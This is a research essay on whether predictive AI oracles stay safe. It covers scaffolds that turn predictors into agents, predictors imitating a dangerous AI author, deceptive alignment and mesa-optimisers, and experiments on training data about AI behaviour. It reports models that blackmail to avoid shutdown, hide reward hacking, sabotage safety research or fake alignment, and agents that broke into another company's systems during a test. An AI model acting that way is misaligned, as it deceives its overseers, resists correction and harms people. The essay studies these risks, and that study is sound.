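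This weakens Branwen's claim that the best agents will probably be more intelligent than the best tools, and possibly much more so. But the estimate dates from 2023, and companies have since used much more reinforcement learning, so the share is probably lower now. The amount of computing is also a poor guide to where the danger comes from, because a short period of training might be enough to give a model a goal.

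Barak expects that if many agents draw their intelligence from the same kind of model, a world of competing agents is more likely than one dominated by a single agent, though he adds that this might be no safer. Agents that share one predictor would also share its errors, just as ten countries that rely on one forecaster would all get its false alarms at the same time. Access to the predictor also matters more if, as in Barak's forklift analogy, most of the intelligence is in the model. Since a goal can be given in one line of text, whoever obtains the model would already have nearly everything needed to build a powerful agent.

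### Rules for scaffolds, access and weights

A government could regulate the scaffold directly by requiring every bank's agent to state its goal in plain text, record each action and ask a person before doing anything irreversible. *AI Safety* likewise recommends combining a trustworthy predictor with independent verification and operational controls across the whole system. Such rules can bind a licensed bank, whose managers have something to lose, but they do little against someone who writes a scaffold in secret, because a scaffold can be a very short program.

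A company that keeps its predictor on its own servers can see the questions customers send, limit how many they ask and refuse those that seem to be leading towards something harmful. However, a loop can be hard to recognise from the questions alone. An insurer might legitimately ask for a million forecasts of what would happen under different policies, and the company would not see what the insurer did with the answers.

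Neither of these controls works against someone who has a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. They can run the model on private computers, with any scaffold and no record. Securing the weights therefore matters even for a predictor that is harmless when it only answers questions. A developer can't take back weights it has published, so it would have to decide in advance whether it could accept every agent that anyone might build with them.

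### How Bengio would meet the demand for agents

Bengio no longer presents his Scientist AI proposal as an alternative to agents. He told 80,000 Hours that "what the world is demanding and building are these agents", and that he had overemphasized safe oracles in earlier presentations. Wiblin says this demand was, until recently, the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI. Under Bengio's plan, companies would first use the predictor as a guardrail around the agents they already have, and LawZero would later develop an agent based on the predictor.

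The first stage would suit the market better, because a company could keep its existing agent and add a second model to check it. Bengio agreed that this would roughly double the computing cost if the checker had to be as capable as the agent, although he thinks a specialised checker could be smaller. The second stage would need a model about as large as the leading ones. He said LawZero could not afford that alone, so companies, governments or philanthropists would have to pay.

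Bengio thinks that companies take risks to avoid falling behind, and that they would have a commercial reason to adopt a method that was both safe and equally capable. But Wiblin suggested that a leading company would be reluctant to move a fifth of its staff to an uncertain project, while one that was already losing might take the risk, and Bengio found this plausible. Critics whom Wiblin mentions doubt that the method would be as sound in practice as in theory, and fear that it would arrive too late to matter.

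The safety case for this future agent, the product customers most want, is also less developed than the case for the predictor. Bengio said in April that the same kind of mathematics could be extended to an agent, but the paper he and his colleagues published in July does not attempt this and lists safety arguments for agentic scaffolds as future work.

Bengio expects that laws will still be needed even if AI has a safe design. Someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail, or tell the system to fend for itself. He would like countries to agree to build advanced AI only by safe methods, not to use it to dominate one another, and to share its benefits. He thinks a proven method would make such rules easier to pass, because governments now fear that safety requirements would hold back their own companies.

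### What the argument assumes about people and about the model

The argument that people will turn oracles into agents rests mainly on assumptions about people and markets. Someone with access to the predictor must want it to act, let it act without approval, and get past any rules against doing so. None of this depends on what is inside the model, so a predictor that had no goals and could never develop any would be just as easy to turn into an agent. The agents that companies have built since 2023 are strong evidence that people want predictors to act. They are weaker evidence that people will let them act without approval, since a company can build an agent and still require a person to approve its important steps. Whether people can get past the rules depends on laws that governments have yet to write and on how well companies protect their models.

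The model itself only has to forecast well enough that choosing actions by its forecasts achieves difficult goals, even when people try to prevent it. A poor predictor in a loop would soon run into trouble and would probably be easy to stop. Training the model to be more honest and accurate would make the loop more effective, because a scaffold needs true forecasts whether its goal is good or harmful.

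In his argument about intelligence, Branwen also assumes that a model trained on the results of its own actions will outperform one trained only on records. If he is right, competitors will go beyond building scaffolds and train the model on the results of the loop, rewarding it for success. The goal could then end up in the model's weights instead of in a readable line of text. If Barak and Bengio are right, companies could get most of the benefit without changing the predictor. Bengio says LawZero first has to show that its training makes small models more honest without making them less capable than others of the same size.

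## What if the accurate answer is one a dangerous AI would write?

Asking a predictor what a careful expert would write protects a finance ministry only if the predictor is imitating a human. A predictor trained to continue text has to infer from the prompt who is writing. Once AI systems produce much of the best work, the most likely author of an excellent report may be an AI. If that AI is dangerous, an accurate prediction of its report could be dangerous too.

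Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues make this argument in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), although they favour using predictors. They think careful prompting is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models, but that one of the main dangers of this approach is that the model might imitate other AI systems.

### The likeliest author

Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show next. The model's "camera" is the process by which people write texts, put them online and collect them for training. Given a prompt, the model infers what sort of world, and what sort of author, would have produced that text, and predicts how the text continues.

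A few words in a prompt can change the author a model infers. When the researchers gave a GPT-3.5 model the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution existed. When they added a research organisation's name to the title, it wrote a report claiming to present a full solution. The report didn't contain one, but the model had inferred a more ambitious author.

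High-quality work is increasingly a sign that an AI produced it. An exceptionally good game of chess must have come from exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 a game that good almost certainly came from a program. A GPT-3.5 model ended an essay on the future of AI by stating that an AI had written it. Hubinger and colleagues caution that the model's developers had also trained it to act as an assistant, which may have influenced the result.

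Bayes' rule shows how quickly the likeliest author can change. Suppose the ministry prompts its predictor with the opening of a report that experts consider the best ever written on preventing bank runs. In this invented example, AI systems write 1 per cent of all reports. One in 100 AI reports is that good, compared with one in 100,000 human reports. The chance that an AI wrote the report is then

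(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.91

Out of ten million reports, about 1,000 excellent ones come from AI systems and 99 from people. A predictor that reproduces these proportions will write an excellent report as an AI about 91 per cent of the time, although people write 99 per cent of all reports.

An AI author isn't necessarily dangerous. If one in ten of the AI systems that could write such a report would use it to mislead readers, about 9 per cent of the answers would imitate a misleading author. That figure depends on the predictor's estimate of how many of these systems would mislead. The predictor can make this estimate without examples of dangerous AI in its training data, as long as it recognises that dangerous systems could exist and what they might want to write.

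A predictor will imitate a more capable AI imperfectly. But Hubinger and colleagues argue that nobody should trust a human researcher who was trying hard to write what a malign superintelligence would write, and that hundreds of such people could threaten human survival. Still, the imitation can't contain a trick the predictor couldn't work out, so today's models could do much less damage this way than stronger ones.

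This can happen even if the predictor has no goals. The author it imitates intends to mislead, but the predictor need not, just as a novelist can write convincing letters from a murderer without wanting to kill anyone. A more accurate predictor would imitate that author more convincingly. Whether a predictor might also acquire goals of its own is a separate question.

The argument applies most directly to predictors that continue text. A system that estimates the probability that a bank will fail doesn't have to model who wrote the answer. Scientist AI's developers want to separate estimating facts from predicting text by labelling claims in the training data as claims rather than facts.

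### Asking for a human author

Hubinger and colleagues warn that, without a remedy, predictors would be safe only in a world that was already going to be safe. A ministry that asks for a report from the future will probably get a harmless one if the AI systems that would write it are likely to be harmless, and a dangerous one if they are likely to be dangerous.

Asking about the present doesn't avoid the problem. The researchers suspect that current models given a future date rarely predict the future, and instead predict what someone today would write under that date. But a person today is so unlikely to write a report far beyond present knowledge that the predictor may infer that a powerful AI already exists and wrote it.

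Their basic remedy is to write prompts that point to human authors. The ministry could name respected economists and a trusted journal. Developers could also attach accurate dates and web addresses to all training texts, so that a prompt could specify a reliable source. But a prompt can only describe what the "camera" would record. Showing an economist's name on the report can't establish that the economist wrote it, because a deceptive AI could put the same name there.

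Developers could also remove all AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model learns never to predict an AI author. This fails if the filter misses some AI text, and nobody knows how to ensure that a model learns this rule instead of another that fits the same data. Even a perfect filter might not be enough, because a powerful AI could persuade people to write what it wanted.

Another remedy is to specify a date before advanced AI existed. These invented figures illustrate how much that helps and where it stops helping.

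| Report the prompt describes | Share of reports that AI systems write | AI reports that are this good | Human reports that are this good | Chance that the author is an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding, present day | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| Outstanding, dated 2010 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Almost beyond human ability, dated 2010 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 billion | 99% |

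The earlier date works well for a report that a brilliant person could have written in 2010. But if almost nobody could have written the report, a secret AI becomes the better explanation, even though one was very unlikely to exist then. A model trained only on old texts would not know about later AI, but it would have less to learn from and might be less useful. A model that knows what happened after 2010 might treat such an advanced report from that year as fiction or as a sign of tampering.

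The ministry could also describe a world in which advanced AI never arrives. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditions such as a disaster that destroys chip factories, a long slump in AI research, or a nuclear war that some researchers survive. Here too, the less likely the condition is, the more likely it is that the predicted evidence for it is forged. Suppose the predictor gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a deceptive superintelligence already exists and would forge any evidence the ministry describes. If the disaster has a 1 in 50 chance, the chance of forgery is about 5 per cent, but it rises to about 83 per cent if the disaster has a 1 in 5,000 chance.

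The last figure depends on the assumption that the superintelligence would always forge this evidence. If it did so only 1 per cent of the time, the chance of forgery would fall from 83 to about 5 per cent. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the risk falls in this way. But the risk depends on the predictor's probabilities, which officials may not know when they write the prompt.

Splitting a large task among many separate requests makes each answer less remarkable and so more likely to come from a human. But officials can't build on the answers by feeding them back into the predictor, because a year's research that appears overnight again suggests an AI author. Many requests also raise the chance of at least one bad answer. If each answer has an independent 9 per cent chance of imitating a misleading AI, the chance that at least one of ten does so is about 61 per cent. The risk would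 not accumulate like this if the predictor treated such authors as either all human or all dangerous AIs.

Hubinger and colleagues also consider giving the model a description of a world in which developers build AI safely. This requires someone to know what safe AI would look like, and that person could try to build it directly. Accepting only answers that a computer can check, such as formal proofs, would exclude almost everything people want from a powerful AI.

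Their final suggestion is to ask for less. They expect careful prompts to raise the safe limit from the work of an ordinary person to that of the best conceivable group of people, but no further. If a request goes beyond what any human society could produce, the model will almost certainly predict an AI author. Officials should also avoid asking for better work than the model can produce, since this makes an AI author more likely without improving the answer. These limits would still allow a great deal of useful work, but not the superhuman work that draws many developers to advanced AI.

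### Agents inside an ideal predictor's hypotheses

In 2016 Paul Christiano described a more abstract version of the problem, in which even an ideal Bayesian predictor could give biased answers because some of its explanations for the data contain agents. The argument concerns the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which Mark Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). This prior gives every possible string of data a starting probability by adding up the weights of all the computer programs that output it. A program *L* bits long has weight 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs count for more.

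The argument then has four steps.

1. The predictor keeps every program that fits the data so far and averages their predictions according to weight.
2. Some short programs describe simple laws of physics and run for long enough that intelligent beings evolve inside them. The prior doesn't penalise a program for taking a long time.
3. Those beings might work out that someone elsewhere makes important decisions with such a predictor. They could then arrange the part of their own world that the program outputs so that it matches that person's data.
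4. They match the data until a decision that matters to them, and then output whatever would influence it.

Suppose the ministry uses such a predictor for its bank records. The true explanation must describe our physics and specify where in the universe those records are, which together might take 1,000 bits. If a program containing scheming beings needs only 980 bits, it starts with 2²⁰ (about a million) times the weight. Both programs fit every past record equally well, so more records of the same kind won't separate them. The scheming program will therefore dominate the forecast when the two programs' predictions finally differ.

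Critics doubt that the scheming program would be shorter. The beings would have to guess which of countless data streams to imitate, and dividing their efforts would give each forecast less weight. Defenders answer that the beings could concentrate on data used for important decisions and choose whichever part of their world is easiest for a program to output. The true explanation has to identify the ministry's records without that help. The dispute depends on the lengths of programs that nobody can write down, so the figures of 1,000 and 980 bits could as easily be reversed.

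Another objection concerns computing power. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* contends that the beings inside a program could predict what the predictor containing them will do only if understanding the prior well enough to control its output takes less computing power than using it. A commenter replies that such gaps are common, because different algorithms often solve the same problem with very different efficiency. The beings would need a more efficient method than the predictor's own.

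No real system can use the universal prior, because no computer can calculate it exactly. Neural networks favour some explanations over others in ways that researchers only partly understand, and a network that answers in seconds doesn't do enough computation to simulate the history of a civilisation. So the argument doesn't show that any existing model contains scheming agents, but it does show that honesty, as Bengio and colleagues define it, isn't enough to make a predictor safe. An honest predictor follows its prior, so it will give a manipulative answer if its prior favours a manipulative explanation.

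Hubinger and colleagues describe a related danger that doesn't require the universal prior. A capable predictor might give some probability to its data coming from a simulation run by a future AI, which could change what happens next at will. An unlikely prompt would raise that probability. This is a problem for the counterfactual oracle, which forecasts what will happen if a random draw hides its answer. If the ministry got the same kind of forecast from a text predictor by describing a rare draw in the prompt, the predictor might take the draw's convenient result as evidence of a simulation or tampering.

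### What stories about AI do to a model

Developers of chatbots do the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues recommend. They prompt the model to continue a conversation in which one speaker is an AI, so it is always predicting what an AI would write. The model's behaviour may then depend on how its training text describes AI systems, and much of the text about AI consists of science fiction and warnings about AI that deceives people or resists being switched off. Alex Turner's *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) gave a name to the worry that such text makes models misbehave.

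Researchers can test this on current models, although such tests don't show whether a predictor asked for superhuman work will imitate a dangerous author. In early 2025 Hu, Wright and colleagues trained Anthropic models further on invented documents, as described in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. One set of documents described Anthropic's Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of a task. The other described a Claude that never did this. Neither set contained examples of reward hacking.

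In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent of responses after the first set and fell to 3.5 per cent after the second. But the first set did not increase reward hacking in the next-largest model. The researchers then trained a smaller model more as a company would before release. This removed the increase in the worst behaviour, such as rewriting the tests that grade the model's code, though some small effects remained.

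In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea from the start of training. They built four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, small by current standards, and varied only the text about AI. Two models got extra invented documents, about 1 per cent of their training text. In one model's documents AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. For a third model, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI. They then had each model choose between two actions in thousands of situations, where one action was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown.

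| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations like those in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With added stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| With most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With added stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the first two models were close to guessing in situations that resembled the documents. The added stories of bad AI had a small effect there and none elsewhere. Stories of good AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. After further training to turn the models into assistants, and with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good stories chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model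 with ordinary web text. The model with bad stories also did better than the one with ordinary text, so the bad examples didn't make the finished assistant worse.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers gave one copy 340 million tokens (short pieces of text) of good stories and another the same amount of bad ones. They then trained both copies in mathematics and coding, without any safety training. On the questions written by Tice and colleagues, the models differed in the expected order, but by less. In tests with realistic conversations, the two usually behaved about equally well. In tests that let them act with tools, neither differed significantly from a model that had seen no extra stories. The good behaviour the stories taught seems not to have carried over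 to tasks unlike the stories.

Anthropic got a more encouraging result. In 2025 tests, its models blackmailed fictional engineers up to 96 per cent of the time to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude why* (Anthropic, 2026) traces this behaviour mainly to the models' original training on text, which later safety training had done little to correct. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, together with stories of AI systems behaving admirably, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The better-behaved models kept their advantage through further training, but that training was aimed at making them harmless, whereas OpenAI's was aimed at mathematics and coding. This may explain part of the difference between the two companies' results, though they also used different documents.

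Euronews (2026) reports that Anthropic also said the original source of the blackmail was internet text that portrays AI as evil. The experiments in Anthropic's post support the claim that the behaviour came from the original training, but they don't separate the effect of stories about evil AI from the effect of the other training text. To do that, the company would have to remove the stories and train the model again, as Tice and colleagues did with their small model.

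One interpretation of the blackmail, in The Next Web (2026), is that the model was completing a familiar story about a cornered AI and had no goals of its own. In an interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans similarly guesses that most sophisticated agency in current models works through characters they adopt, with no hidden alien agent underneath, though he thinks reward hacking may be a partial exception. If he is right, a character's goals can matter a great deal even if the model has none.

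If training text shapes the character, developers might hope to choose a good one. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had trained on first. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), however, researchers trained a model on documents saying that reward hacking was compatible with being well behaved. The model affirmed this even when challenged in a debate, but reward hacking still led to wider misbehaviour.

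Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how fragile such a character can be. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about fictional dispatchers who choose trading ships according to a charter of fair rules, even when another ship would be more profitable. They then trained it on 8,192 examples of choices where the fair ship was also the most profitable. When fairness and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. They repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, replaced by choices that put profit first. That model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, although in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as in the first experiment.

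The later training method also mattered. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of examples and the model answered without reasoning first, the charter documents made very little difference, and the model usually chose profit. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then sent the profitable ship anyway.

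## Can a system trained only to predict acquire goals of its own?

A predictor that imitates a scheming author is not necessarily scheming itself. But some researchers expect that training a system hard enough, even only to predict, would eventually give it goals of its own. If that happened, a finance ministry could use the system exactly as its developers intended and still receive forecasts chosen for their effects rather than their accuracy.

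### How training could produce a system that searches

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of how this might happen. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective the system contains in some explicit form. A bottle cap is good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

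Training is itself an optimiser, because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters for those that reduce error. If the resulting network also searches through options for those that best meet some objective, it is an inner optimiser, which "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a "mesa-optimiser". No programmer writes the inner objective, which is whatever happened to produce good results in training. The paper compares this to evolution, which selected organisms for passing on their genes. Plants do this with fixed responses. People make plans, but for things like food and friendship, and some decide to have no children.

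Searching helps most when situations vary too much for training to prepare a response to each one. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose training can spend *P* units of effort, and the network will meet *N* kinds of situation that each need a different response. Building a network that can do *x* units of searching whenever it runs costs *f*(*x*). The total effort applied to each situation is then

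(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Training effort must be divided among all situations, while a network that searches can focus on the current one. In the invented figures below, *P* is 1,000, each unit of search uses up 10 units of training, and a network can do at most 20 units of search.

| Kinds of situation | Effort per situation without searching | Effort per situation with maximum searching |
|---|---|---|
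| 5 | 200 | 180 |
| 100 | 10 | 28 |

A predictor trained on much of what people have written has to handle very varied text, so on this account it should benefit from searching. Training also tends to favour simpler networks, and a short general method can replace a long list of special cases. Training on a single complicated maze might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze.

Learning to predict people may also push a system toward having goals of its own. People plan, so a system that predicts them may need something like their judgement, including reasons for preferring one option to another. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that such a system could reuse the same mechanisms to make its own plans.

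Other factors make a model less likely to learn to search. In 2019 developers used far more computing power to train a model than to run it, which favoured working out responses in advance. Training also changes a network in small steps, and a partly formed search procedure may be no more useful than none. Hubinger and colleagues were sure that the systems of the time contained no dangerous inner optimisers. Since then, developers have trained models to write long private chains of thought before they answer. This gives a model more computation for each question and somewhere to keep intermediate results, both of which Hubinger and colleagues had expected to make inner optimisers more likely.

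A predictor can search without being an agent. For example, it might search for the explanation that best fits a bank's records and report the resulting probability, without considering what depositors will do when they read it. It becomes an agent if it searches through possible answers and ranks them by their effects, so whether it is an agent depends largely on its inner objective.

### Why the inner objective could be the wrong one

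Training selects a network for its outputs, and different objectives can lead to identical outputs. Evan Hubinger gave an example on the podcast AXRP in which developers train a model on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then give it larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. In the small mazes, a model that learned to reach the exit behaves the same as one that learned to reach green arrows. In the larger mazes, the first goes to the exit and the second goes to the arrow, perhaps very skilfully.

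Training a model continually after release doesn't remove this problem. Hubinger argues that the model must still generalise to each new case, and developers can correct it only after it has acted. That is good enough for most mistakes, but not for irreversible ones.

Substitute objectives can also be easier to pursue than the real one. If people cared only about passing on their genes, a child would have no reason to avoid stubbing a toe until it worked out that the injury slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Pain gives the child a reason without that calculation. A system trained to forecast might similarly learn to prefer forecasts that resemble those of successful analysts, which would work well as long as the analysts were right.

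### Accurate until it matters

More training would normally expose a wrong objective, because the objective would sometimes lead the model to make mistakes, which training would correct. Hubinger and colleagues describe an exception they call deceptive alignment. A model with the wrong objective works out what its trainers want and provides it, so that they don't change the model before it can pursue its own objective.

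One example is a robot that makes five runs on a small grid. Its trainers want it to reach corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The trainers will correct it only after the first run and after the second. If it goes to B on the first run, they will change its objective, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A on both runs, they will leave it alone, and it can reach B in the remaining three. A robot that knew all this would do what its trainers wanted for as long as they could correct it.

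Hubinger and colleagues propose three conditions that must hold before a model would do this.

1. The model's objective covers what happens after training has changed the model.
2. The model can work out that something is selecting it, and roughly what for.
3. The model expects the corrections to stop at some point.

A capable predictor could easily learn that it is in training. In the paper's example, a system that forecasts technology shares might get data about current AI to improve its forecasts, and could infer its own situation from that data. Internet text also includes a great deal about how companies train and release models, so models trained on it could learn that corrections usually stop after release.

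A predictor is less likely to have an objective that outlasts the question it is answering. Hubinger and colleagues think such an objective would most plausibly arise if the training tasks required planning from one episode to the next, and predicting existing text doesn't require this. But if one did arise by accident, training might not remove it, because there is almost nothing to correct in a model that always gives the answers its trainers want, for whatever reason.

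A good forecasting record cannot rule out that a predictor has goals of its own, so Bengio and colleagues try to limit the chance that training produces such a predictor.

### Whether hard problems require steering

Soares and Yudkowsky make the stronger claim that goals would come with ability, without needing an accident of training. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI defines "wanting" only by behaviour. An AI wants an outcome, in this sense, if it keeps working towards it whatever obstacles appear. People wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

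Soares argues that wanting in this sense and the ability to complete long, difficult tasks are "more-or-less the same fact". Unexpected events keep disrupting plans, so a system that changed its target after each one would rarely achieve anything difficult. He adds, with less argument, that the target need not be the one its developers trained it on. He expects the system to pursue "a tangled web of correlates" of the training target, much as humans came to desire things that correlated with reproduction.

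Very capable oracles would become agents if their answers had to contain whole plans. Soares uses chess to explain why. No oracle could list all its moves at the start of a game, because it would need a reply to every possible sequence of moves by the opponent. Similarly, a ministry's complete plan to rescue a bank would need about 3.5 billion branches if it involved 20 decisions, each depending on which of three things had just happened.

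Soares concludes that an oracle asked for such a plan has only a few possible answers. It could report that it found no plan or ran out of memory, which would be useless. It could recommend running another reasoning system to respond to events, and people would then have to make that system safe. Or it could return one action at a time as people report each new development, though they might be unable to judge an action on its own. In that last case the oracle is choosing the actions, so calling it an oracle is falsely reassuring.

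Christiano objected in the discussion of the essay that a system can be good at finding actions that would achieve something without wanting it. If people can ask the same system how to achieve the opposite, the goal came from the question, and they can change it by asking a different one. Arguments for catastrophe need more than this skill, because they rely on people being unable to control or test what the AI wants. Christiano thinks a capable model is more likely to want reward, or something correlated with reward, than to want things simply because it can carry out long tasks.

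Another participant suggested a way for an AI to complete long tasks without acquiring long-term goals. During a six-month project, a reviewer could rate how promising each hour of the AI's work looked, and the AI would learn to produce work that the reviewer approves of. It might be less effective than an AI trained on the final result, and it might learn to flatter the reviewer, but it would have less reason to develop goals about what happened in month six.

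The argument about branching plans doesn't apply to forecasts. The ministry can ask whether a bank will fail and get one number, and nothing in the outside world has to change for that number to be correct. For a harder forecast, such as how a new payment system will affect bank runs, the oracle might still have to compare dozens of theories, abandon the ones that fail and return repeatedly to the original question. By Soares's definition it would then want something, but that could be just an accurate answer, and the obstacles it overcame would be gaps in its own reasoning. It would start to steer people only if it also wanted something else, such as the officials' approval, and the argument from difficulty gives no particular reason to expect that.

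*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that training an AI purely for prediction would probably lead it to steer toward outcomes eventually. In a 2023 essay, Yudkowsky pointed out that predicting text can be much harder than writing it. Someone can easily multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes, but a system that has to predict the primes after reading the product must factorise it, which is far harder. The example shows that a predictor may need abilities well beyond those of the people who wrote the text, but it doesn't show that the predictor would have preferences about the world.

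AI systems have become better at long tasks since Soares wrote his essay, and their behavior has become more goal-directed, as he predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed coding tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. Users reported that it hid this from them. But companies made models better at long tasks partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, so the example can't show whether a pure predictor with the same abilities would be as goal-directed.

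### Reasons to expect a faithful predictor

Bengio and colleagues base their proposal on the difference between predicting what agents will do and being an agent. A chess coach who predicts an opponent's next move has to work out what the opponent is trying to achieve, but doesn't start hoping that the opponent will win. The coach does need some of the opponent's skill, which is why Hubinger and colleagues worry that a predictor could reuse its model of human planning, although having a skill is different from having a purpose to use it for.

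Ordinary text also gives a predictor no consistent purpose to adopt. It may have to imitate a frightened depositor in one passage and a banker trying to reassure depositors in the next. Adopting the depositor's goals throughout would make its predictions of the banker worse. One view in the discussion around *Using predictors in corrigible systems* is that a model shows a character's preferences while imitating that character, but that these preferences should be small relative to its predictions as a whole. This view fails if someone prompts the model to play one character for an entire task, as companies do with chatbots.

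Training might instil the objective "predict the data accurately" more reliably than a full account of human values, because it is probably much shorter to describe. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training has to rule out a larger number of simpler objectives when the intended objective is more complex. There are about a billion descriptions shorter than 30 bits, but only about a thousand shorter than 10 bits. In later work on prompting predictors, Hubinger gives this as a reason to prefer them.

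Accurate prediction is a simple objective, which makes training more likely to find it, but this argument is weaker than it looks because deceptive objectives can be about as simple. "Stay in operation" is about as brief as "predict accurately", and a model with that goal that understood its situation would also predict accurately during training.

A model trained on past events can't improve its score by influencing readers, so considering how they will react would be extra computation with no benefit. Any preference about readers would have to arise as a side effect of something that helps it predict, or from a later stage of training that rewards influence.

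### Planning inside language models

Today's chat models are trained to do more than predict text, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about pure predictors. Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and adjust it by reinforcement learning. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* gives the example of a dirty joke. A model may be able to predict that the joke ends in a swear word, but if its developers have trained it not to swear, it will often write a different punchline.

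Some planning probably comes from prediction alone. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic researchers in March 2025, traced some of the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, patterns of internal activity that represent "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The line it then wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted a pattern for "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green".

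In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the last word of a rhyming line in advance, then selected earlier words that would lead to it. The model had already been trained as an assistant, so the experiment doesn't establish which stage of training produced this ability. But training on prediction would reward it, since the early words of a rhyming line are easier to predict if one has already guessed the last word.

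*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, published later in 2025, compared two versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model: one trained only to predict text and one also trained to follow instructions. The text-only version already did some planning when it wrote code, and instruction training refined this ability. On the rhyming task, however, the model made up the line as it went along. So predictive training can produce planning, but not in every model or task.

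These results complicate the claim that predicting a planner isn't planning. To predict what a poet will write, the model sometimes does part of the poet's planning. But the plan covers only the text of one line of verse, and there is no sign that it takes account of what readers will do. An oracle could make such plans without being dangerous, provided that they didn't extend beyond its answer.

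### Bad answers after narrow training

The best-known evidence that a question-answering model can start acting against its users comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, a February 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to coding, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original model almost never did.

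In another version of the experiment, the user in the examples said that the insecure code was for a computer security class. The model fine-tuned on these examples remained well behaved, although the code was the same. The original model had apparently generalised from what its examples implied about the assistant, since someone who secretly gives people unsafe code is probably malicious in other ways too.

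Follow-up work supports this explanation. OpenAI researchers reported in June 2025 that this kind of fine-tuning strengthened internal patterns associated with unpleasant characters, one of which largely controlled the misaligned behaviour. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. The effect also appeared in models that had never had safety training, so it doesn't depend on undoing that training. Another group produced the same misalignment by fine-tuning models, some with as few as half a billion parameters, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports.

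Betley's experiment fine-tuned a model on examples, without reinforcement learning. This is the same kind of training as predicting text, since the model learns to continue a request as the example does. The misbehaviour therefore came from prediction, or more exactly from imitating a character that the examples suggested. The model didn't need tools to misbehave, so a ministry's oracle could fail in the same way if someone corrupted a small part of its training data.

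But these results don't show that the model had a hidden long-term goal. It answered most questions normally, and many of its bad answers announced hostile intentions that a scheming model would hide. It behaved more like an actor who keeps slipping into a villain's part. A more capable and consistent model that behaved this way could still do great harm.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that reinforcement learning could start the same process. Its researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage safety research and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared. Reinforcement learning taught the model to cheat, but the other misbehaviour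 seems to have come from associations with cheating that it had learned from text.

### Why Bengio thinks agents misbehave

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber-security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was one of a series of incidents that year that led Bengio to propose a more general explanation. In September, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he traced such behaviour to how developers train the most advanced models. He uses words like "seek" to mean that a system behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded, as a plant seeks sunlight.

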